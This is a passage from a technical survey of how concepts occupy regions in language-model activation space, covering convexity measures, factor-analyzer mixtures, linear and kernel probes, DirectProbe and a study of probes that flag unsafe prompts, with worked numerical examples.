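The closeness of exact translations is a firmer finding than the full order, which places paraphrases on the outside. When the paper estimated the covariance matrix from other sentences, exact translations remained the closest pairs in all 92 configurations, but the full order held in only 41. The paper calls the tight group of exact translations the invariant core of a concept, surrounded by a spread that depends on how the concept is expressed.

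### How a region shrinks when the concept narrows

The second collection has 3,840 sentences in 48 chains of five levels. In 20 of the chains, each level makes the concept more specific: report, audit report, environmental audit report, annual environmental audit report, certified annual environmental audit report. Another 20 add details that are already typical of the concept, as in report, written report, written dated report. The other eight are test chains that pile up near-synonyms ("large big huge object") or hedges ("somewhat partly fragile object"). Each level has 16 differently worded sentences containing its phrase.

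The descriptive chains are an essential comparison because all 16 sentences at a level contain the same phrase. A longer phrase gives the sentences more words in common, which would draw their averaged activations together even if the meaning had not changed. The paper keeps sentence length nearly constant across levels and tests whether narrowing has an effect beyond that of description. Three English speakers compared pairs of phrases without knowing which kind of chain they came from, and picked the intended phrase as more tightly defined in 179 of 180 cases.

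Narrowing moved the average activation farther from its starting point than description did at every layer of all four models. When measured by Euclidean distance, the difference was often small relative to its uncertainty. The confidence intervals were separate at only 21 to 33 per cent of layers in three models, but at 93 per cent in Gemma. When measured by Mahalanobis distance, they were separate at at least 98 per cent of layers.

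To measure contraction, the paper adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues for the 16 sentences at a level:

log-volume = Σ log λᵢ

A cloud that narrows in every direction has a lower log-volume. Between the first level and the last, log-volume fell further in the specific chains than in the descriptive ones at 97 to 100 per cent of layers. The average gap was between 1.8 and 2.6, depending on the model. Sixteen points span at most 15 directions, and λ is a squared width, so the cloud shrank by roughly 6 to 9 per cent more per direction in the specific chains than in the descriptive ones. The effect is modest but unlikely to be chance. Shuffling the chain labels 10,000 times, at the one layer tested in each model, produced a gap as large in at most 0.24 per cent of shuffles.

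The choice of nouns does not explain the gap either. Seven nouns, including "report" and "invoice", occur in both kinds of chain, and restricting the comparison to them left the gap almost unchanged in three models and lowered it from 2.60 to 2.07 in Gemma. However, the near-synonym chains contracted about as much as the specific ones in Pythia and Qwen, even though "large big huge enormous object" is hardly a narrower concept than "large object". Some of the contraction may therefore come from unusual stacks of adjectives, but the comparison is imprecise because there are only four near-synonym chains.

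The number of sentences also limits what the experiment can show about shape. A common measure of shape is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. It equals the number of directions when the variances are all equal and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. A sample of 16 points from a simulated cloud with a true ratio of 40 gave 10.7, so the paper uses the ratio only to compare samples of equal size. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the ratio was lower for specific phrases when the activations came from the last token alone. This suggests a more stretched cloud, but 16 sentences are too few to establish how stretched any one concept's region is. The study does not alter activations, so it does not test whether later layers respond differently to the tighter cloud.

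### Gärdenfors' claim about convexity

Variances describe how far a region extends, but a banana and a sausage can have the same variances. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a claim about this further aspect of shape decades before anyone could examine a language model. He models human concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions stand for qualities such as hue, size or sweetness, and proposes that natural concepts, roughly those that people pick up easily and that many languages have a word for, occupy convex regions. A region S is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it:

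for all x and y in S and all t from 0 to 1, tx + (1 − t)y is in S

If two shades count as red, every shade on the line between them should count as red too.

One reason to believe this is that convex concepts are easy to learn, since a learner who has seen a few examples can fill in everything between them. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, add that the pattern is very regular for categories close to perception, such as colours, tastes and vowels. Another reason is that convex concepts help people communicate. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, treat a conversation as a continuous mapping between the speakers' spaces and look for a fixed point, a meaning that the exchange maps back to itself. Such a point generally exists when concepts are convex, so two people can settle on a joint meaning even if they began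 with different spaces. A third reason is that if people sort things by the nearest typical example, their concepts are Voronoi cells, which are convex.

*A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) argues that all of these reasons rest on controversial assumptions. For example, the prototype argument assumes that distance is measured the same way for every concept. Suppose that "report" is a broad concept with its prototype at (0, 0), that "audit report" is a narrow one with its prototype at (3, 0), and that distances from the broad prototype are halved. The region for "audit report" is then a disc whose diameter runs from (2, 0) to (6, 0), and the region for "report" is everything outside it. The "report" region is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (7, 0) but not (4, 0), which lies between them. This complication is realistic if concepts differ in breadth,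 as the contraction results suggest.

Hernández-Conde also objects that convex properties can vary together in a non-convex way. Human ages form an unbroken range, and so do human heights, but the midpoint between a 50-centimetre newborn and a 170-centimetre 80-year-old is a 110-centimetre 40-year-old, which is far from typical. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, respond to a difficulty with convexity by requiring only star-shaped sets. A set is star-shaped if it has a central point from which the straight line to every member stays inside the set, though the line between two other members may leave it.

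Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, accepts an evolutionary argument for convexity in colour terms, but finds the argument hard to extend to nouns such as "apple", which combine colour, shape, taste and more. Most concepts that researchers look for in language models also combine several kinds of properties. Gärdenfors regards convexity as an empirical hypothesis, so it is reasonable to measure it.

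### Measuring convexity in a network

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues did so in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) for networks that process images, sound, movement data, medical images and text. The figures here come from the 2023 preprint, though *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025. Tětková and colleagues defined each class's region by training a linear classifier on the last layer of a frozen network and using its predictions as labels at every layer.

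The Euclidean score applies the definition of convexity directly. For two texts that the classifier assigns to the same class, the procedure places ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations at some layer, then runs each point through the remaining layers and the classifier. The score is the share of points that are still assigned to that class, averaged over many pairs. At the last layer it has to be 100 per cent, because a linear classifier's output for each class changes linearly along the line, so the class with the highest output at both ends also has the highest output everywhere between them. At earlier layers the score tests more than a probe boundary, because it also depends on how the later layers transform each point.

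The graph score uses paths between neighbouring activations instead of straight lines. The method connects each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on that path that belong to the class. A direct connection counts as 1 and a missing path as 0. A region can do well on one score and badly on the other. In a curved band of activations, the shortest paths may stay inside the band while straight lines between its ends leave it. A class made of two separate clumps may be convex in the Euclidean sense but have no path between the clumps.

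A change of coordinates can also affect the scores differently. Stretching or skewing the whole space keeps straight lines straight, so it preserves Euclidean convexity. But it can change which activations are neighbours, which changes the graph and can therefore change graph convexity.

The text model was RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, trained to fill in masked words. The classes were 20 newsgroup topics from about 18,000 posts. Before fine-tuning, the graph score stayed roughly level across the layers, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because the Euclidean score must reach 100 per cent at the end. The two scores showed no particular correlation across topics, which Tětková and colleagues attribute to classes that consist of disconnected pieces.

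Fine-tuning the whole network on the topics raised both convexity and accuracy, with accuracy going from 60 to about 69 per cent. The graph score stayed below 100 per cent at the last layer because some topics are so closely related that the shortest path between two posts on one topic runs through posts on another. All the graph scores were well above the roughly 5 per cent that random labels produce for 20 classes.

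Convexity may also predict how well a network learns, but only weakly. In the preprint, over classes from all five kinds of data, convexity before fine-tuning correlated with the share of a class's members that the network recognised afterwards at 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. These correlations account for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an announcement from the Technical University of Denmark, makes the stronger claim that "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn" a specialist task. The link need not mean that convexity helps, because a class that differs clearly from all others would tend to have both a convex region and good recognition. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also found that convexity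 goes with closer agreement between networks and human behaviour, but in vision transformers only.

### A concept shaped like a ring

A ring is a good and realistic test for the claim, since the days of the week lie on a circle in some models. Suppose that all activations for "day of the week" lie between 0.8 and 1.2 units from a centre. If we place ten evenly spaced points on the line between two activations on opposite sides, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), including both ends, only the ends lie in the ring. The concept therefore fails the convexity test. It isn't star-shaped either, because a line from any point in the ring to the opposite side crosses the hole.

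The ring's graph score depends on what else is in the space. If the hole in the ring is empty, the shortest path between opposite points has to follow the ring for about 3.14 units, and the score is 1. If another concept's activations fill the hole densely, a path through them is only 2 units long and the score drops. Two researchers could therefore get different scores for the same days in the same model because one of them sampled more concepts.

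The Euclidean score of Tětková and colleagues can miss the hole in the ring. At the last layer, a linear classifier that assigns the whole ring to "day of the week" must also assign the middle to it, so the score is 100 per cent even though no text produces an activation there. The score describes the region the classifier assigns to a class, which can be much larger than the region the class's activations occupy.

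The result also depends on the concept. A single day occupies a short arc, and its nearest-centre cell is a convex wedge, so "Monday" can satisfy Gärdenfors' convexity requirement while "day of the week" violates it. "Day of the week" is a common notion that children learn early, which counts against treating the ring as an arrangement of seven natural concepts rather than a natural concept itself. For language models, it seems more useful to ask how many simple pieces are needed to cover a concept than to insist on one.

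### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activation space in pieces of this sort. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, covers the activations of one layer with K overlapping clouds, each of which has its own centre and its own few directions of variation. For an activation h in cloud k, the model is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

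μₖ is the centre of the cloud, the columns of Wₖ are the cloud's local directions (ten in this study), z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. The covariance matrix of the cloud is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all clouds share. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves doesn't change the covariance, so the subspace they span is meaningful but a single column need not be.

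To assign an activation to a cloud, the method compares how probable it is under each:

Rₖ(h) = πₖ N(h | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here Cₖ is the covariance matrix, N is the normal density and πₖ is the cloud's overall share of the data. If two clouds have different covariance matrices, the border between them is generally curved, so a region under this rule need not be convex. Training uses no labels and adjusts the centres, directions, noise and shares to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds.

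Some of the clouds were narrow, such as one around the word "National", whose local directions separated its uses in sport and politics. Others were broad, such as one for film and fiction genres, with directions for fantasy, television series and detective stories. Gemma's clouds tended to be narrow and to follow particular words, whereas most of Llama's were broad even when there were 32,000. The clouds in both models became narrower as their number grew, so the size of a region depends partly on how many the experimenter chooses to have.

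A theme often spanned several clouds. For 670 clouds, Shafran and colleagues found the three with the nearest centres and had a language model judge whether they shared the theme. At least one neighbour did in 61 per cent of cases, and all three did in 20 per cent. For example, separate clouds for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The method could also cover a ring or a bend with several short pieces. It cannot prove that each piece is a stretched cloud, because it assumes that shape.

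A sparse autoencoder represents an activation by adding up many directions from one dictionary for the whole space, while the mixture usually needs two parts, a centre and an offset from it. To compare how well people can interpret these parts, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and calculated what share of the parts' total length came from parts that made sense in context. The mixture scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29. For the mixture, people judged whether an offset placed the activation among similar examples, while for the autoencoders, a language model checked whether existing descriptions of the directions matched the text. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but its exact size means little because the criteria were different.

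Interventions give a better comparison. One benchmark for locating concepts tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a certain variable and change the model's answer by patching only that part. Three of the variables are facts about an entity (continent, language and country), and one is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For both the mixture and the autoencoders, a training procedure used labelled examples to select the relevant components. DAS, a supervised method that learns the relevant subspace from scratch, indicates what is achievable.

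| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
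| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoders in all eight cases, but it did not beat ordinary principal components for the answer position in Llama, where they scored 74.3. In a further test on Gemma, the procedure could use only the centres of the clouds. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for the answer position fell from about 80 to 39. So the region an activation falls in gives most of the information about a place that the benchmark tests, while the answer position depends on where the activation lies within a region.

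To steer the models, Shafran and colleagues moved a prompt's last activation h part of the way towards a centre μ, replacing it with (1 − α)h + αμ. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. Steering towards a centre had a median score about twice that of the autoencoder directions in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one of Llama's two layers. Contrastive directions also did worse than the centres in most settings. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

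The test prompt was only "I think that", which favours the centres. At α = 1 the formula discards the original activation, but such a short prompt gives that activation little information to lose. Testing a prompt that contains a question would show whether moving towards a region can add a concept without erasing information about the rest of the text.

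## Boundaries drawn by a classifier

Shafran and colleagues found regions before interpreting them. Probing reverses that order, because the researcher labels the activations before training a classifier to divide them.

### Scores and distances

A linear probe gives an activation h the score s(h) = w·h + b, and its boundary is the flat surface, at right angles to w, where the score is zero. The signed distance from h to the boundary is

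s(h) / ‖w‖

If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the activation (4, 2) scores 10. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the activation lies 2 units from the boundary, on the concept's side. Doubling both w and b would double every score but leave the boundary where it is, so scores from different probes aren't comparable unless converted to distances.

### Three ways to fit a flat boundary

The simplest method sets w to the difference between the concepts' average activations, m₁ − m₀, and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. This w is the contrastive direction, and the boundary is their Voronoi border.

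Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also considers how the activations spread around those averages:

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

S is the covariance matrix within the concepts, so LDA gives less weight to directions of high variance, as Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose both concepts have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with means at (0, 0) and (4, 2). The difference of means, (4, 2), points mostly along the first axis. LDA divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (0.25, 2), a direction almost entirely along the second axis. If the activations for each concept are normally distributed and the concepts are equally common, the difference of means classifies 73 per cent of activations correctly and LDA 87 per cent. The two boundaries coincide when the spread is the same in every direction. LDA's advantage also depends on a good estimate of S, which is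 hard to get from a few hundred activations in thousands of dimensions.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. Given enough data, it finds the same boundary as LDA if both concepts form normal clouds with the same covariance. The two methods can give different boundaries when the clouds are irregular. For example, suppose two equally common concepts lie on a line, with averages 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. If a tenth of the second concept's activations move out to around 24, its average rises to 6, and LDA's boundary, the midpoint between the averages, moves from 2 to 3. The logistic boundary stays at about 2.03, because activations far out on the correct side already have a probability close to 1 and hardly affect the fit. Support vector machines (SVMs) reduce the influence of distant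 activations further by choosing the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest ones.

The proportions of the training data matter as well. Return to normal clouds with averages 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. With equal numbers of each concept, the boundary is at 2. If the first concept makes up 90 per cent of the data, the two are equally likely at the point x where

0.9 · exp(−x²/2) = 0.1 · exp(−(x − 4)²/2)

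Taking logarithms gives 4x − 8 = ln 9, so x is about 2.55. The boundary has moved by more than half a standard deviation, although the activations are unchanged. A probe with the new boundary misses 7.3 per cent of examples of the rarer concept instead of 2.3 per cent, but it makes fewer errors overall because it misclassifies only 0.5 per cent of examples of the common one. Logistic regression shifts the boundary in this way, as does LDA when its offset includes the class frequencies, but the midpoint between the averages stays at 2. The position of a probe boundary therefore depends partly on how many texts of each kind the researcher collected.

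### Directions from facing pairs

The difference of means and LDA both depend on entire clouds, including activations far from the other concept. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, uses only the activations that face each other across the gap. The method has four steps:

1. For every activation of each concept, find the nearest activation of the other concept.
2. Keep a pair if one member is the nearest to the other, and each member is the nearest of its own concept to at least one activation on the opposite side.
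3. Subtract one member of each pair from the other and scale the difference to length 1.
4. Search for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to these differences.

Suppose one concept has activations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the other at (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (10, 5). The nearest neighbour of (10, 5) in the first concept is (2, 0), but the nearest neighbour of (2, 0) in the second is (2, 1), so (10, 5) has no pair. The remaining pairs all point straight up, along (0, 1). The difference of means is (2.25, 2), which leans far to the right because it includes (10, 5).

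The unit vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the differences is their average, rescaled to length 1. A concept boundary vector is therefore close to a difference of means computed from the border pairs alone. It gives a direction but no offset, so defining a boundary also requires choosing where to place it, such as on a surface through the midpoints of the pairs.

Walker tested the method only on image models, mainly a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept in a 64-dimensional layer. Walker compared the boundary vectors with concept activation vectors, which are the weights of a linear probe. Moving activations along the boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's logit faster, and it suppressed the original digit more. Turning a 0 into a 2 also took a smaller shift, even for zeros far from the boundary.

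Walker also added the vector between digits 1 and 2 to the vector between 2 and 3, and checked whether the sum resembled the vector between 1 and 3. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than probe weights. But differences of means, which the study doesn't include, pass automatically before rescaling, since (m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃) = m₁ − m₃. The result is therefore weak evidence for looking at the border.

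The method may also depend on very few activations. In a vision transformer, Walker found fewer and fewer facing pairs in later layers, and treats the decline as information about the shape of the border. Mislabelled examples are a more serious risk, because one deep inside the wrong cloud will form pairs there. Walker used only digits that the network had classified correctly, but labels for concepts in text are rarely that clean.

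### Curved boundaries

A flat boundary can fail when a concept occupies several separate clusters. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of stripes. Suppose a network places tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can separate any two of these animals, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

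The example depends on having only two dimensions. In three, a plane can separate four compact clusters into any two groups, provided that the clusters' centres don't all lie in one plane. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so this difficulty should arise mainly when a concept has very many clusters or the activations stay close to a low-dimensional surface.

To draw a curved boundary, Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how close two activations are with a kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart:

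κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²)

They collect 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, and train an SVM with the score

s(h) = Σ αᵢyᵢ κ(h, hᵢ) + β

Here yᵢ is 1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without it. Training sets the offset β and the weights αᵢ, many of which can be zero. The concept activation region is the set of points that score above zero. It can have several disconnected pieces. Rotating the space doesn't change the region because the kernel depends only on distances. Far from all the examples, every kernel value is close to zero, so the score approaches β and all remote points receive the same label.

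The main tests used networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. Curved boundaries were more accurate than flat ones on new examples, especially in deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain this with Cover's theorem, by which flat separation gets harder as the number of dimensions falls, since the deeper layers of these networks have fewer dimensions. In the digit network, the layer before the output has only five dimensions for ten digits. In ResNet-50, an image network, that layer has 2,048 dimensions, and curved boundaries were 89 per cent accurate on the bird concepts, compared with 87 per cent for flat ones. Language models also have layers with many dimensions, so curved boundaries would probably not be much more accurate there, except for I-shaped or ring-shaped concepts.

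Crabbé and van der Schaar also compare two scores for the link between a concept and a class. Their region score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. The older score, TCAV, is the share of those examples for which a small step along the probe's weights raises the network's probability for the class. Across bird species, the region score correlated at 0.86 with how often the concept actually occurs, and TCAV at 0.52. This comparison favours the region score because that score estimates how often a concept occurs. TCAV measures how the network responds to the small step, and a concept can be common in a class without influencing the prediction.

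The only test on text used a small convolutional network for film reviews. A curved boundary separated sentences containing positive adjectives from those without, with 87 per cent accuracy on 60 new sentences. But the sentences without positive adjectives came from poems, so the classifier may have learned to recognise poetry instead. Crabbé and van der Schaar leave large language models to future work.

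### Regions without a chosen classifier

Choosing between flat and curved boundaries in advance can decide the result. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, try to avoid the choice by considering every classifier that fits the training data. They call this set the version space:

V = {c : the training error of c is at most ε}

No one can list every classifier that correctly separates the labelled activations, but each one's boundary must pass between groups of activations with different labels. DirectProbe looks for these groups. It starts with each activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with another label. Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls, the smallest convex regions that contain them, intersect. When no more clusters can be merged, each concept consists of one or more convex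 pieces.

The method gives a practical way to count the simple pieces that a concept needs. A concept that surrounds another in a plane, like a ring whose hole is filled by the other concept, needs at least three pieces. The method still relies partly on classifiers, because it checks whether two clusters overlap by searching for a flat surface between them, then measures the width of the gap with a linear SVM.

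Zhou and Srikumar applied the clustering algorithm to word vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. Their labels were grammatical and semantic, such as part of speech or the role of a preposition. For the 17 parts of speech, the algorithm found exactly 17 clusters in four of the five models, so flat boundaries could separate the training data completely. In RoBERTa-large it found 1,487 clusters, but a linear SVM still classified 99.97 per cent of the same data correctly. The number of clusters is evidently very sensitive to a few misplaced words, which makes it a poor measure of how curved the boundaries need to be.

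The distances between clusters are more informative. Zhou and Srikumar compared the last layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning the model on each task. They measured the accuracy of the best classifier they could find and the smallest distance between clusters with different labels.

| Task | Smallest gap, before → after | Best accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 0.78 → 4.23 | 77.5% → 81.6% |
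| Function of a preposition | 0.33 → 2.69 | 86.1% → 88.4% |
| Part of speech | 0.30 → 0.77 | 93.6% → 96.0% |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.42 → 4.73 | 86.9% → 90.0% |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.35 → 1.08 | 91.5% → 94.8% |

The gap and the accuracy both rose on every task, but the size of one is a poor predictor of the size of the other. The smallest gap reflects only the closest pair of labels, and it would also grow if fine-tuning made all the vectors longer.

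Within a single layer, the distances between label clusters predict errors well. When Zhou and Srikumar sorted pairs of labels by this distance, the 20 closest of the 45 pairs in the noun-relation task accounted for 93 per cent of the best classifier's confusions. The clusters can also help identify doubtful labels. In "our new mobile number is", the annotators had given "our" a broad category of relation, but BERT's vector lay nearest to the cluster for possessors. Either label is defensible, depending on whether a phone number counts as a possession.

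### Safe and unsafe prompts

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) used flat boundaries to detect unsafe prompts. They tested four text-generating models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders (models that turn texts into vectors), including BERT-base. The prompts came from eight fields, such as finance and education, and from collections of disguised hate speech and attempts to override a model's instructions. A multilingual set covered 16 languages other than English.

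For each English data set, Ermellino and colleagues trained on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts. They calculated an LDA direction at every layer, projected another 100 prompts onto it, and computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They picked the layer with the highest AUROC and trained a logistic regression and an SVM there. In the cases they checked against an exhaustive search, the selected layer always scored within 0.015 of the best one.

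The table gives logistic regression's F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are actually unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts detected. If half the prompts are unsafe, a classifier that labels every prompt unsafe scores 0.67.

| Prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| Law | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| Education | 0.928 | 0.836 |
| Messaging on social media | 0.800 | 0.697 |
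| Attempts to override instructions | 0.878 | 0.818 |
| Disguised hate speech | 0.749 | 0.699 |

A single direction therefore separates safe from unsafe almost perfectly in some fields and only moderately in others. The LDA direction, the logistic weights and the SVM weights are generally three different vectors, so "single direction" in the title means that one direction is enough, not that only one exists.

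Part of the separation comes from vocabulary. In BERT-base, the AUROC for education prompts was already 0.97 at the embeddings, before any layer had combined information from different words, and no later layer improved on it. For disguised hate speech, where individual words are less informative, the AUROC rose from 0.73 at the embeddings to 0.79 in BERT-base, and from 0.55 to 0.83 by the middle of the network in Llama 3.2 3B. The hate-speech results are better evidence that a model computes something about safety, even though the separation is weaker.

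The probes also beat several existing safety filters. On finance prompts, the best filter, Granite Guardian, scored 0.875. But the probes were trained on 500 labelled prompts from the same benchmark, while the filters applied definitions of harm learned in their own training. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a few hundred relevant labels help than that using the model's internal activations does.

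Users of such a probe should also reconsider its offset, since most real traffic is harmless. Suppose safe prompts score 0 on average and unsafe prompts score 4, each with a variance of 1, and the boundary is at 2. The probe then classifies 97.7 per cent of each kind correctly, but if 1 per cent of prompts are unsafe, about 70 per cent of its alarms will be false.

### Many boundaries fit the same labels

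The residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 dimensions, and 500 training activations span a subspace of at most 500, which leaves at least 2,572 dimensions orthogonal to every training activation. Adding a vector from the remaining dimensions to the classifier's weight vector w changes no training score, but it can change the label of a new activation. Unless the training activations are affinely dependent, some flat boundary separates them perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, so perfect separation of the training data is not evidence of a concept.

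Researchers can answer part of this objection. Most training methods penalise long weight vectors, which rules out components that add length without improving the fit. Accuracy on new texts then shows that the boundary captures something beyond the training examples, but it can't show that w is the only direction that would have worked. Walker rotated a probe's weights on simple two- and three-dimensional data and found that the classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles.

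The choice of method can also greatly affect results in practice. On Thai prompts, Ermellino and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.737 from BERT-base with logistic regression but only 0.528 with an SVM. With Llama 3.2 3B, the two scores were 0.773 and 0.765. Zhou and Srikumar found that even the same type of classifier could vary by about 8 percentage points between training runs on one of their preposition tasks. A researcher who wants to interpret w, rather than just use the predictions, should fit it several times on different samples and report the angles between the fitted vectors.

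### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe may succeed by learning the task from its training labels, using the activations only to identify the words. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test for this. In a control task for parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the activations can't contain them as a linguistic property, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

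A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random tags. Suppose a linear probe reaches 95 per cent on the real tags and 65 per cent on the random ones, while a larger probe reaches 96 and 92 per cent. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its selectivity is 4 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations.

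Low selectivity doesn't prove that a property is absent, because a large probe may be able to memorise random tags and still read real ones from the activations. Zhou and Srikumar also point out that using only linear probes would misjudge models whose concepts need curved boundaries. It seems best to report several probes of different sizes with their controls. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) presents Probe-Ably, a software tool meant to make such comparisons easier, and warns that the pitfalls of probing can lead to premature or incorrect claims.

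Controls are harder to design for whole prompts. If each prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new prompts, so control accuracy will be near 50 per cent whatever the probe has learned. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a test of this kind by refitting their classifiers on shuffled labels. Such a test can rule out a chance result, but it can't detect a probe that has learned topic or vocabulary instead of the intended concept. For safe and unsafe prompts, a stricter control would assign random labels to recurring topics and check how well the probe learns them.

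### Readable but unused properties

A probe can find information that later layers ignore, as in the earlier example of a model that records whether a text came from a newspaper. Ermellino and colleagues use an intervention to try to rule this out for safety. They take an activation that the probe classifies as unsafe, subtract α units of the probe's normalised weights, and run the same probe on the result. At α below 4, nearly all the activations switch to "safe", while steps in random directions have almost no effect. They conclude that the probe's direction is causally involved in the model's decisions.

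The conclusion doesn't follow, because no later layer takes part in the test. Subtracting αw/‖w‖ from an activation changes its score to

s(h) − α‖w‖

so the label must switch as soon as α exceeds the activation's distance from the boundary. This would happen with any linear probe, including one trained on random labels. Random steps have little effect because a random direction in a space of this size is almost at right angles to w. The experiment measures how far unsafe prompts lie from the probe boundary, which is useful to know, but it can't show an output boundary. For that, the altered activation would have to go through the remaining layers, with the researcher checking whether the model's answer changes.

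A probe may detect information that the model itself doesn't use. This objection matters a great deal for steering, where probe weights did much worse than contrastive directions in *CLaS-Bench*. It matters less for monitoring, because a filter that detects unsafe prompts is useful whether or not the model relies on the same information.

### New texts

A boundary that works on one collection of texts may fail on another even if the concept keeps the same direction. If a new style of writing adds 1.5 to every score in the earlier example, where the averages are 0 and 4 and the boundary is at 2, the probe misassigns 31 per cent of the first concept instead of 2.3 per cent. The AUROC stays at 0.998 because all the scores have moved together, and shifting the boundary to 3.5 restores the original error rate. If the new texts separate the concepts along another direction, shifting the boundary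 will not help, and the AUROC will also fall.

Both kinds of change are plausible in language models. Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that a new context moves words in a partly shared direction and also rearranges them. *Meaning Contracts* reports that the distances between sentences can depend mostly on which languages they are written in. An offset learned from English could therefore be wrong for Chinese even if the same direction represented the concept in both languages.

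Ermellino and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field and language because, they argue, what counts as unsafe depends on context. Their scores show that a good boundary exists in many settings, but not that a single boundary works for all of them. The amount of training data also affected the scores. With the encoder UAE-Large, logistic regression on disguised hate speech improved from 0.729 to 0.784 when the training set grew from 250 to 5,000 examples of each kind, so the probe trained on the smaller set had not found the best boundary, even for texts from the same source.

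Crabbé and van der Schaar tested a change of setting, though with images. They replaced the background of each bird photograph with a random scene and kept the concept regions they had learned from the originals. The correlation between their region score and the true frequency of each concept fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. A comparable test for text would train a probe on prompts about finance and apply it unchanged to prompts about law. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC would help distinguish a misplaced offset from a direction that no longer separates the classes.

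## Boundaries found by moving from one activation to another

To find an output boundary rather than a probe boundary, researchers move an activation in small steps and run the remaining layers after each step. They usually move it along a straight line between two activations that the model produced.

### The interpolation experiment

The simplest version comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. It takes two prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The experiment has four steps:

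1. Run both prompts and save the activation at the last position after the first layer. Call these activations A and B.
2. Mix them as A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values.
3. For each α, run the first prompt again, patch in the mixture at the same position and layer, and let the remaining layers compute from it.
4. Measure how far the resulting last-layer activation lies from the one that the first prompt produces without patching.

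If F(X) is the last-layer activation after patching in X, this distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

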